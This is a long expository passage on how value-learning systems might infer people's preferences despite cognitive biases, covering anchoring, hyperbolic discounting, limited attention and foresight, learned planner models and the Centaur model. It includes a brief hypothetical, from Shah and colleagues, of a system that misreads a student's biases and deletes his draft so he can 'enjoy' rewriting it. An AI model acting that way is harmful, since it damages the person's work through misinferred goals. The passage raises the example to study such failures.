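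The circularity is a bigger problem for some biases than for others. A system could detect a false belief about whether the salad contains nuts without knowing what anybody wants, because that is a fact about the salad. A lapse of self-control is harder to detect. Claiming that the woman lacked self-control on Tuesday means claiming that she took the doughnut although she preferred the salad, which assumes the preference that the definition was supposed to identify.

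Armstrong proposes describing biases without mentioning what the person really prefers. One such description is "taste counts for three times as much near the till", which a system could in principle test. But calling this change an error requires a standard to measure it against, and the description gives no reason to treat the weights away from the till as the right ones. She may worry too much about her health everywhere else and relax only near the till.

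### Three standards for an error

Psychologists mostly began by using consistency as the standard for judging people's reasoning and choices. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) recount in *Resource-rational analysis* that experiments suggested people systematically violate the laws of logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Psychologists call these violations cognitive biases.

An observer can check for consistency without knowing much about what a person wants. If the woman prefers salad to soup, soup to a doughnut and a doughnut to salad, no ranking of the three lunches fits all her preferences. The check doesn't show which preference is the mistake. It also misses errors that leave a person's choices consistent with one another, as anchoring did in the digits experiment.

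Consistency also depends on assumptions about preferences. Cunningham (2024), in *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs*, points out that researchers can check a judgement of distance or weight against the truth, but never observe the true value of a choice. They can only look for inconsistencies between choices, and for that they must assume something about which preferences are reasonable. If the woman eats salad on Mondays and doughnuts on Fridays, she is inconsistent only if the day of the week shouldn't matter to her.

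A more demanding standard is the best plan for a given reward function. On this standard, she should choose the act a that maximises

Σ u(o) × p(o | a),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the value of an outcome to her, and p(o | a) is the probability that the act leads to it. This has the advantage of giving every mistake a size, in units of lost value. But it needs the reward function, so it brings back the circle.

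The standard is also impossible for anyone to meet. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) repeats Herbert Simon's example of chess, where finding the best move would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations. Everyday situations can involve hundreds of variables, and a person who reasoned about one of them strictly by logic and probability might not reach even a first conclusion in her lifetime.

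*Resource rationality* is the optimal use of the time and mental capacity a person has. It builds on *bounded optimality*, an idea from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program would make that machine perform better. A person can always be resource-rational in principle, since this only requires using the best strategy available to her. In a lunch queue, the best strategy may be to take the first acceptable dish. Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*.

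This standard is fairer to people but harder for a value-learning system to apply. The system needs both the person's reward function and an account of which mental operations she can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. Researchers who build these models start with assumptions about time and effort and revise them if the models predict badly, which is ordinary scientific practice. But a system that could adjust both the rewards and these assumptions could explain almost any habit as a sensible use of limited attention, including taking whatever is nearest the till.

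### The case that anchoring is no error

Anchoring was one of the original examples of irrationality. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was higher after a high number, though under probability theory the wheel should have had no effect.

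Outside the laboratory, however, people usually mention numbers for a reason. If a colleague asks whether a bottle of wine cost more or less than £40, it probably didn't cost £4. Lieder argues that when you know little about the answer, it is rational to treat such a question as a clue, and that it may therefore be rational to start your estimate from the number in it.

In Lieder's model, a person moves away from that starting point by repeatedly considering small changes to her estimate, and she is more likely to accept a change that makes it more plausible. After enough steps, the starting number would no longer affect her estimate. But each step takes time, so she takes only as many as best balance the time spent against the expected error.

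A simplified example shows why she should stop early. Suppose her first guess is £4 too high, each round of adjustment halves the error, and each round takes 40p worth of her time. Three rounds cost £1.20 and leave an error of 50p, for a total of £1.70. Two rounds would total £1.80 and four would total £1.85. So she should stop after three and accept an estimate still 50p too close to the anchor. If her time were worth twice as much, she should stop after two, with an error of £1.

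Experimental support for this is good but not uniform. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether the anchor came from the experimenter or from themselves. But in most earlier studies, paying people for accuracy had not reduced the effect of anchors provided by the experimenter. Simmons and colleagues later found that motivating people to be accurate made them adjust more only when they knew which direction to adjust in. Lieder (2020) extends the argument to availability, so two rows of the table may describe sensible shortcuts.

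These models are about estimates of facts. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, apply similar reasoning to a person who is unsure how much she values something. She starts with a rough belief about its value, and thinking about it gives her a noisy estimate. She can also tell, more or less reliably, whether it is better or worse than a *reference point*, such as the car she already owns. If it is better, she can rule out some low values, so her estimate goes up. If it is worse, her estimate goes down. She combines these pieces of information by Bayes' rule. The comparison has no effect if she already knows exactly what the thing is worth to her.

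Two members of the team, Graeber and Enke, ran an experiment that fits this model. People heard how much someone else had wanted to be paid for a number of tasks, such as $8 for 20 tasks, and then named the payment they would want for completing 10. They asked for more when the other person had asked for more, and for less when the other person had faced more tasks. A preference for naming numbers close to the ones they had just heard could explain the first effect, but not the second.

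The standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates, which is also the first step in the model, is enough to show how an anchor could inform someone. Suppose a customer believes that a box of chocolates is worth about £3 to her, with a variance of 4. She then hears the number £7 and treats it as a noisy signal of the value, with a variance of 12. The weight she should give the signal is

4 / (4 + 12) = 1/4,

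so her new estimate is

3 + 1/4 × (7 − 3) = £4.

Her variance falls from 4 to 3, so she is also a little more certain than before. If £7 was the shop's usual price, and usual prices are about as informative as she assumed, then £4 is a better estimate than £3. A system that "corrected" her anchoring by moving her estimate back to £3 would discard what she had learned from the £7 price.

### When she knows the number is random

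The last two digits of a social security number contain no information about chocolates. A customer who knows this should treat the signal's variance as infinite, which gives it zero weight and leaves her estimate at £3. Yoon and colleagues' figure of 23 cents in the dollar implies a weight of 0.23, which would be correct only if the random number were about 30 per cent as precise a guide as everything the bidders already knew about the goods.

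Dean and colleagues' model implies that people's first valuations are noisy and their later ones orderly. But they note that it doesn't necessarily predict that random anchors determine the first valuation, and that it has no role for memory cues that a person perceives as entirely uninformative. So the model can explain why students priced the keyboard above the trackball, but not why their digits affected both prices.

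Cunningham suggests that people form quick judgements unconsciously, using associations they can't inspect. The customer may unconsciously treat any number near a price as informative, because most such numbers are, and so arrive at a value of £4. She knows that this number is random, but she doesn't know how much it contributed to the £4, so she can't tell whether to take off £1, £2 or nothing. Cunningham compares her to someone following a bloodhound, who can feel the dog pulling but can't smell what it smells.

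On this account, it is reasonable for her to trust the £4, although she would have reached £3 if she could have combined all her conscious and unconscious knowledge. Cunningham's proposal is a sketch, and he marks the part about decisions as unfinished. The proposal predicts that paying people for accuracy will make little difference once they are attentive, which fits the older experiments with provided anchors better than the newer ones.

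Resource rationality is a standard for judging the customer's strategy, and a good strategy can still produce a mistaken price. So £4 may be the wrong figure for a system that buys chocolates for her. She used a shortcut because she had little time and couldn't observe how she reached her judgement. A system that has her price, the random number and a good estimate of how much the number affected the price doesn't have the same limits, and could work out the £3.

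That calculation assumes that the chocolates have a definite value to her, which Ariely and colleagues doubt. It also assumes that the number changed what she believed but not what she enjoys. Dean and colleagues accept that a reference point can change enjoyment too. They observe that lukewarm water feels more pleasant after cold water than after hot. Someone who pays more for a lukewarm bath after a cold swim has made no mistake, and a system that lowered her price would underestimate what the bath is worth to her. If hearing £7 makes the chocolates taste better, the customer's extra £1 is not a mistake either, even when she knows that the number came from a wheel.

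## Writing a known bias into the model of the person

Some biases are regular enough to write down as a formula. An engineer can then specify the form of the bias, leave its strength unknown, and have the system find the strength that best fits the person's behaviour.

The woman who gives taste more weight near the till is an easy case. Let m be the multiplier on taste there. The salad scores 1 for taste and 4 for health, and the doughnut scores 3 and 0, so near the till the doughnut leads by 3m − (m + 4), or 2m − 4. If she chooses the doughnut 88 per cent of the time and the rationality parameter is 1, noisy rationality implies a lead of 2, so m is 3.

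This assumes that the system already has her scores for taste and health. Fitting both the rewards and the bias to the same behaviour is harder. Work on this largely starts with *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

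### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

The main bias in their model is hyperbolic discounting. A reward that arrives after a delay of d steps counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is.

Suppose k is 1, and a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. The café is three steps past the doughnut shop. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6 / (1 + 5) = 1.0 and the café for 10 / (1 + 8) = 1.11, so she prefers the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café for 10 / (1 + 3) = 2.5, so she now prefers the doughnut. A constant discount rate could not produce this reversal.

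How she responds to this depends on whether she expects it. A *naive* planner expects her future self to keep her present priorities, while a *sophisticated* planner knows that she will be tempted. In the formulas, the two differ only in how they predict a later choice. The naive planner measures delays from the present, and the sophisticated planner measures them from the time of that later choice.

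Evans and colleagues put both kinds of planner on a small grid map with a café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The other branch is closer to her starting point, so her route is poor whether she prefers doughnuts or the café. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

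These odd routes put bounds on the café's value. Suppose the distances are the same as above and the café is worth v. Alice set out for the café, so v / 9 was more than 6 / 6, and v is more than 9. She then went into the doughnut shop, so v / 4 was less than 6, and v is less than 24. If Beth's detour adds two steps, it was worth taking only if v / 11 was more than 1, so v is more than 11. She needed the detour only if she would otherwise have given in at the doughnut shop's door, so v is again less than 24.

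A woman who didn't discount at all would walk straight to the café whether it was worth 7 to her or 700. So a bias can make behaviour more revealing, if the system models the bias correctly. Horter and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' related finding that modelling people's structured irrationality can give better estimates of their rewards than assuming they are perfectly rational.

The range for v depends on k. If k is 0.25, Beth's detour implies that v is between about 9.3 and 10.5. Since k is also unknown, the system has to infer the two together. Evans and colleagues' system starts with uniform priors over the rewards, k, the rationality parameter, the person's beliefs about which places are open, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each combination is given her route.

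It infers from Alice's route that she is either naive or extremely noisy. Beth's route has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed. She may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café when she found out.

In another test, the system observes three walks by the same person, who goes to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the same detour as Beth. A version of the model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model assigns a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the café. That figure depends partly on the prior, and it rises if the engineers give very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability.

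### How people explained the same walks

Alice and Beth are fictional, so Evans and colleagues had no record of what the two really wanted. Instead, they compared the system's inferences with those of human subjects.

In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated several explanations, and the highest rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route and 40 people did so for Beth's, without seeing any earlier walks. The model's three leading explanations of each route matched people's, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have liked the other branch better. This ranking makes sense, because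 temptation explains the routes only if the café's value falls within a limited range.

Finally, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent of their answers favoured the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the margin of error is 7 points either way, which makes the result compatible with an even split, and because a share of people's answers measures something different from one model's confidence.

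Even perfect agreement would only show that the system interprets strangers the way people do. People may be good at this in familiar situations like lunch, as Evans and colleagues assume, but the researchers list finding a different standard among their priorities for further work.

### What a known discount curve leaves open

The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found under hyperbolic discounting remains even if the engineers have the form and strength of the bias exactly right. Their example of a gym helps to show why. Buying a membership costs a woman 1, exercising costs her 16, and the benefits, one step later, are worth 30. If k is 1, the whole plan is worth

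−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

to her at the start, which beats going home for 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

A naive planner therefore buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated planner foresees that she won't use it, so she doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who buys the membership and exercises because she sticks to her original plan.

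Suppose another woman gains 1 point from buying a membership and loses 1 point by exercising, which brings her no later benefit. At the start, she values buying at 1, because she intends to go straight home afterwards. Once she is a member, she values exercising at −1. The first woman has the same two values, so if both are naive they behave identically, even in how often they slip. An assistant that gave every moment equal weight should persuade the first woman to exercise, for a total of 13 points, and leave the second alone. But it can't tell which of them it is watching, even though it knows their discount curve and that they are naive.

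Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated planners determines their rewards except for additions and subtractions that cancel out under the person's own discount curve, but usually not under a different one. In nearly every environment the paper considers, if two curves give different weight to the very next step, behaviour under one leaves the rewards too ambiguous to work out the right behaviour under the other. This is a serious obstacle to correcting the bias, which requires replacing the person's curve with a better one.

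Economists narrow the possibilities with *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some factor affects a person's future but not what she enjoys now. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, apply them to sophisticated planners with *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, an approximation in which everything after the present gets one extra discount on top of a constant rate. The restrictions usually determine both discount factors, but the estimates are imprecise because the restrictions don't capture preference reversals well. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) uses a different method to get a unique answer for sophisticated planners who make a limited number of decisions. Both results depend on the economists' own assumptions, and an exclusion restriction is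 partly an assumption about what the person values.

### Drivers who leave the ice out of the plan

A person can also plan badly because she overlooks something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer from people's actions what they tend to overlook. They build on a theory by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which people plan with a mental picture that includes only some of the objects in a scene. For example, an overtaking driver has to think about the car ahead and the car in the next lane, but can usually ignore one parked at the roadside.

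Call the set of objects in her picture C. She chooses the actions that would be best if nothing else existed. The picture is worth

V(s, π_C) − |C|,

where V(s, π_C) is the reward she can expect from acting on it in the real scene s, and |C| is the number of objects in it. The second term charges her one point of mental effort per object. If she were choosing pictures only by this formula, she would be making sensible use of limited attention.

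Banerjee and colleagues add biases in the form of weights. A weight λ for ice, say, raises or lowers the score of a picture for every ice patch it contains. The probability that she uses picture C is then

P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ × nᵢ(C)),

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the picture. A negative weight makes her more likely to overlook that type of object. She picks one picture at the start of a trip and keeps it to the end.

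The system observes her actions but not her picture, so it has to add up the possibilities. For each picture, it multiplies the probability that she chose it by the probability of every action she took, on the assumption that she did choose it:

P(trip | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) × Π π_C(aₜ | sₜ).

The sum runs over pictures and the product over the steps of the trip. The system then looks for the weights that make the observed trips most probable.

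The researchers tested this on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Drivers gain 100 points for reaching the goal, lose 10 for hitting a cone, and lose 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no direct penalty but gives a 40 per cent chance of sliding sideways. The team simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a random weight between −50 and 50 for each type of object, and recorded 125 trips by each driver. The system recovered the weights for ice and cones well but the weight for parked cars badly.

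Some invented figures show why. Suppose a driver averages 90 points if she plans around an ice patch and 85 if she ignores it. Including the ice in her plan is 4 points better after the one-point deduction for effort. With no bias, she includes it on about 98 per cent of trips. With a weight of −10, she includes it on about one trip in 400, so the bias is easy to see. If ignoring a parked car would instead bring her average down to −20, including it is 109 points better, and still 59 points better with a weight of −50. She will practically always include the car, and so will a driver with a weight of +50, so the system can't tell their weights apart from their trips. A bias that never changes what a driver does can't cause a crash on the grid, but it might matter in another setting, and the system would have no warning of it.

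The second test used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers picked scenes in which drivers had to merge, give way or change lanes. They simulated 215 drivers who had biases about the position, direction and approach of other vehicles and could attend to only one other vehicle. Banerjee and colleagues report that the system recovered the weights reliably from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

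These tests are useful for checking whether the method can work at all, but they are easy. The researchers generated the behaviour with the same model they then fitted, so the model was not misspecified. The scenes were real, but a trained program drove the car whose biases the system was estimating. The researchers also gave the system the reward function and the list of possible biases. It would have neither with real drivers. Somebody who brakes for no visible reason may be anxious, in no hurry, or attending to something that isn't on the list.

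### A reward function that would have fitted

Banerjee and colleagues also simulated 100 trips by a driver who tends to overlook ice, and fitted them with inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that she sees everything. The best fit was poor. The original driver went over two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver went over the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They conclude that inferring rewards isn't always enough to capture the behaviour of someone with limited attention. This seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1, which states that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner.

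The theorem allows any planner, whereas this comparison fixed the planner as a noisily rational one. This is only part of the explanation, because some reward function fits even with a noisily rational planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the standard result. If a policy π gives every act some chance, and the reward for each act is log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often the person does it, then a noisily rational planner with a rationality parameter of 1 reproduces the policy exactly. For the woman who takes the doughnut nine days in ten, the rewards are −0.11 for the doughnut and −2.30 for the salad, a difference of 2.2, as before.

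The fitted driver had far less freedom. The researchers kept the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and let the system add at most two bonuses, one for driving on any ice and one for driving on ice between cones. The system could otherwise adjust only the discount rate and the amount of noise. No combination of these settings could make her visit both patches equally often.

A reward function could match how often the real driver makes each move at each point on the road if it gave every such move its own reward. To match whole trips, the rewards would also have to depend on what she did earlier, because a driver who overlooks the ice at the start goes on overlooking it. Such a reward function would only record her habits as rewards, and it would be no guide if the ice were somewhere else. So Banerjee and colleagues' result is best read as a claim that small, sensible reward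 functions can fail to fit behaviour that a few attention weights explain easily.

### Fitting rewards and foresight to real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a reward function and a planning limit together from human data. Their model assumes that people look only a certain number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. In simulated tasks, 52 participants crossed a road on foot and 47 others overtook cars on a highway.

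The system learns one reward function for several planners. Each planner adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians, and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. The system then fits a rule for each planner's weight in each situation.

On episodes held back for testing, the system's best guess at the next action was right 65 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 72 per cent for drivers. The standard method, with unlimited foresight, was right 55 and 63 per cent of the time. But a program that copied the participants without inferring any rewards did better than both, at 69 per cent for pedestrians and 79 per cent for drivers. Better prediction therefore does not by itself show that the system has found what people wanted.

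The rewards themselves changed little. They correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. When Kim and colleagues repeated their own training with a different random start, the two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87. So the limit on foresight mainly affected the predictions, at least in these tasks. On the highway task, the estimate of how much a participant's foresight changed near another car was only weakly reproducible between training runs.

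A planning limit can be useful on a much larger scale, even when the goal isn't to measure it in individuals. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips is probably the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues note that the system predicted routes at least as well when it planned only ten steps ahead as when it planned without a limit.

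Most of these models also assume that the person's policy stays the same while the system watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. A new customer in the canteen may try the soup, the salad and the doughnut before settling on one, and a system that treated her first week's lunches as considered choices would misjudge what she likes.

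### Who decides that it is a bias

An engineer can estimate the strength of a bias from data once he has decided where in the model it belongs. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of a meal as what the person really wants, so their system can conclude that someone who mostly eats doughnuts prefers the café. Another engineer could put the discount factor 1 / (1 + kd) into the reward function. The formulas would be the same and would fit the same walks equally well, but they would now describe a woman who values whatever is both good and close by, and who was right to go into the doughnut shop.

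Some researchers treat the way people weigh probabilities as a bias, and others treat it as a preference. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which models people who adapt their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, lists this distortion among three "irrational mechanisms". *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers how an agent reweights probabilities, but takes the result to reflect the agent's underlying preferences. *Humanline* (2025) builds perceived probabilities into the measure of human utility that it uses to train language models.

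Suppose a woman regularly pays £2 for a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £100, which is worth £1 on average. An assistant that treats how she weights probabilities as a bias would stop buying the tickets, while one that treats it as a preference would buy them for her every week. Her past purchases fit both assumptions, so they would give neither assistant a reason to change.

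## Learning the bias from tasks whose goal is known

Buying lottery tickets doesn't show whether a woman misjudges small chances or enjoys them, but an assistant could also watch her do something whose goal it already knows. In a chess tournament she presumably wants to win, and in a paid task she presumably wants the money. If so, any gap between what she does and the best she could do must come from her planner. Once the assistant has learned the planner, it can return to the behaviour whose goal it doesn't know.

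### From the planner to the reward

R₁ is the known reward function, and π₁ is the woman's policy on the tasks whose goal is known. The first step is to find a planner p such that p(R₁) = π₁. The second is to keep p fixed and find the reward function R₂ such that p(R₂) = π₂, where π₂ is her policy on the tasks whose goal is unknown.

Suppose the woman in the canteen favours whatever is near the till, and that her planner adds a boost b to it:

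P(near) / P(far) = exp(β × (R(near) − R(far)) + b).

A researcher sends her to fetch sealed trays that earn her points. When both trays are worth the same, she takes the near one 96 per cent of the time. The odds are 24 to 1, so b is ln 24, or about 3.2. When the far tray is worth one point more, she still takes the near one 90 per cent of the time. The odds are now 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so the rationality parameter, β, is 3.2 − 2.2 = 1.

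At lunch, she takes the doughnut by the till nine days in ten. Noisy rationality alone implied that she valued it 2.2 points more than the salad. Including the 3.2-point boost gives 2.2 = R(doughnut) − R(salad) + 3.2, so she values the salad 1 point more than the doughnut.

The errands also rule out some of the absurd explanations. An indifferent planner would pick the same tray however many points it was worth, and a planner that sought the lowest score would take the near tray more often as the far tray's points increased. But a planner that responds to points on errands and ignores rewards at lunch would still fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore still applies, and the second step works only if she chooses the same way at lunch as on errands.

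### The first full trial

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this strategy on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted to avoid choosing a bias in advance, because a wrong choice can do a lot of damage. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that assumed he was a hyperbolic discounter might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he could enjoy rewriting it.

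The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. A move sometimes took a person sideways instead of in the intended direction. One person planned optimally. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner who saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident planner who overestimated the chance that a move would go as expected, and an underconfident planner who underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for twelve in total.

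The system's model of the planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network built around a standard planning calculation. Value iteration gives each square a value based on the square's own reward and the value of the best square within reach. Repeating the calculation spreads the effect of distant rewards across the map. The network repeated it ten times with adjustable weights, so it could learn to make the same planning mistakes as the person whose behavior it was trained on.

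The network is also *differentiable*, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted moves. It can therefore use the same method for both steps. It first holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the person's moves, then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards.

One version of the system received 8,000 of a person's policies, with the true rewards for 7,000 of them, and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Another version received no rewards and relied on the assumption that people are close to optimal. The researchers first trained its network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network's weights and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the biased policies. For comparison, they trained other networks to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational planner, then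 kept their weights fixed.

To score each version, they gave the rewards it had inferred to an optimal planner and measured how much true reward that planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Source of the planner | Average over all twelve people | Noisy naive discounter | Overconfident planner without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 98.5 | 82.1 |
| Started near-optimal, then adjusted | 86.4 | 75.8 | 86.7 |
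| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 52.8 | 87.5 |

Learning the planner helped on average, but knowing some of the rewards didn't always help. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of their simulated people were close to optimal, and only the version that learned without known rewards took that into account.

They reached a mixed verdict because the network planned rather poorly. When they replaced it with an exact calculation and watched the optimal person, the score was 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from using the network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias.

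The full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation, which assumed that everyone was optimal, averaged about 96 per cent for the six people without noise, five of whom were biased. The planner learned from known rewards averaged 87. For the six noisy people, the exact calculation averaged 48 and the learned planner 92. So planning accurately with the wrong bias worked better than planning roughly with a learned one, but only when people made no random mistakes in addition to any bias.

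Mistakes about a person's bias also often did little harm in these grids. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality often worked because anyone who eventually reached the best square revealed where it was. An assistant that goes there and stays will collect most of the reward, even if it has misunderstood why the person took an odd route. Few real tasks are like this. For the foreseeable future, the researchers recommend a middle way between learning everything from data and using what is already known about human biases.

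### How far ahead a chess player looks

A system can also learn much less than a whole planner. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) fix the planning method in advance and infer only each person's budget, meaning how long the person runs the method before acting. This inference takes little computation for methods that improve an answer step by step, because running the method for the longest budget also produces the answers for all the shorter ones.

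Jacob and colleagues first simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. Their system inferred this planning budget and the value of each exit together. It predicted 44 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a model of noisy rationality, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The test was easy because the system used the same model that had generated the moves. Even so, the exit values were harder to recover than the budgets, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that errors in those values explain all the remaining mistakes.

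Their chess experiment used moves by real people and assumed that every player's goal was to win. They measured the budget by how much of the tree of possible continuations a search program explored before it chose a move. They trained a program to judge positions using about 6 million human moves, then fitted budgets to 75,000 moves for which they knew the players' ratings and the time limit.

The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, which is good evidence that they measure something real about how people plan. But the budgets hardly improved the predictions. With budgets fitted by player strength, the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, compared with 43.77 per cent for the best existing method and 42.06 per cent for a program that imitated players without searching.

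The chess experiment completes only the first step. The second would be to use a player's budget to infer what she wants outside chess. But someone may spend ten minutes on a chess move and two seconds choosing lunch, so a budget learned from her chess may not apply to her other decisions.

Horter and colleagues use questions with known answers in a similar way, to correct the feedback that trains a language model. Their datasets pair an unbiased answer with one that a particular bias would favour. Another language model estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

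logistic(k × (θ − D)),

where the researchers choose the constants k and θ by testing them on questions whose unbiased answer they know. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice that is 90 per cent likely to be biased gets a rationality parameter of about 0.02, so it has little effect on training. A choice that is 10 per cent likely to be biased gets about 0.98.

Horter and colleagues report that this makes the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers, even when most of the training labels favour them. But they simulated the biased labels, and in practice the method would be used on questions with no answer key. Constants that work well for the Linda puzzle may not work for a choice between two poems.

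### When the stated goal is not the only goal

The strategy fails if the system is wrong about what people want in the known task. Suppose a woman has to guess the price of a box of chocolates. Her best guess is £20, but she has just seen the number 60, and she answers £24. Her pay falls with the square of her error, so on average an answer of £x earns her (x − 20)² pence less than an answer of £20. If she only wants the money, she should say £20, and her answer of £24 shows an anchoring bias that pulled her a tenth of the way from 20 towards 60, since 20 + 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 24.

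She may also enjoy naming numbers close to the one she saw. Suppose an answer of £x bothers her as much as losing (x − 60)² / 9 pence. Her total loss is then

(x − 20)² + (x − 60)² / 9,

which is smallest when x is exactly 24. In this case she has planned perfectly for two goals, and a system that knew about only one of them would learn a bias she doesn't have. Chess has the same problem. A player who tries a reckless opening for fun, or lets her daughter win, would look as if she had planned badly.

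Paying her more for accuracy might not show whether she has a bias or enjoys matching the number. At ten times the pay, a bias that always pulls her answer a tenth of the way toward the number would leave it at £24, while a fixed enjoyment of matching would move it only to about £20.44. But a smaller shift could also mean that she has a bias and worked harder to overcome it, as in Lieder's model of anchoring. If her answer stayed at £24, her enjoyment of matching the number might have grown with the pay.

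Even if the system is right about her goal, it may be wrong to expect the same bias elsewhere. Suppose the pull of a tenth is a real bias, and the system must now estimate what the chocolates are worth to her. She bids £8 after hearing the number 26. If the pull on her bids is also a tenth, the chocolates are worth £6 to her, because 6 + 0.1 × (26 − 6) = 8. If it is 0.23, the average that Yoon and colleagues found for bids, they are worth about £2.62. If a box is on sale for £5, the system should buy it for her in the first case but not in the second.

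Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people use the same planner across tasks very strong, because people probably have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. Anchoring research gives a more specific reason to doubt it. Researchers usually make sure of people's goal by paying them, but in the large meta-analysis anchoring weakened when money was at stake. The payment may therefore reduce the bias the system is meant to learn.

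### Predicting choices without finding the goal

Another approach is to train a large model on so much human behaviour that nobody has to specify a planner. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. *Nature* published a revised version in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary language, including about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model from Meta, to predict the choices.

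Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On a typical choice by these people, Centaur gave the option they picked a probability of about 64 per cent. Specialist models from cognitive science gave it about 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training about 56 per cent. (These percentages are calculated from the reported average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58.) Centaur beat the specialist models in every comparison but one.

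It also did well on experiments missing from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another was a gambling task with three options, while the closest training examples had two. In a third, on logical reasoning, it beat the original Llama, but the researchers had no specialist model to compare it with.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, retested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the participants' earlier choices, Centaur still beat the specialist models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat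 or alternate their answers.

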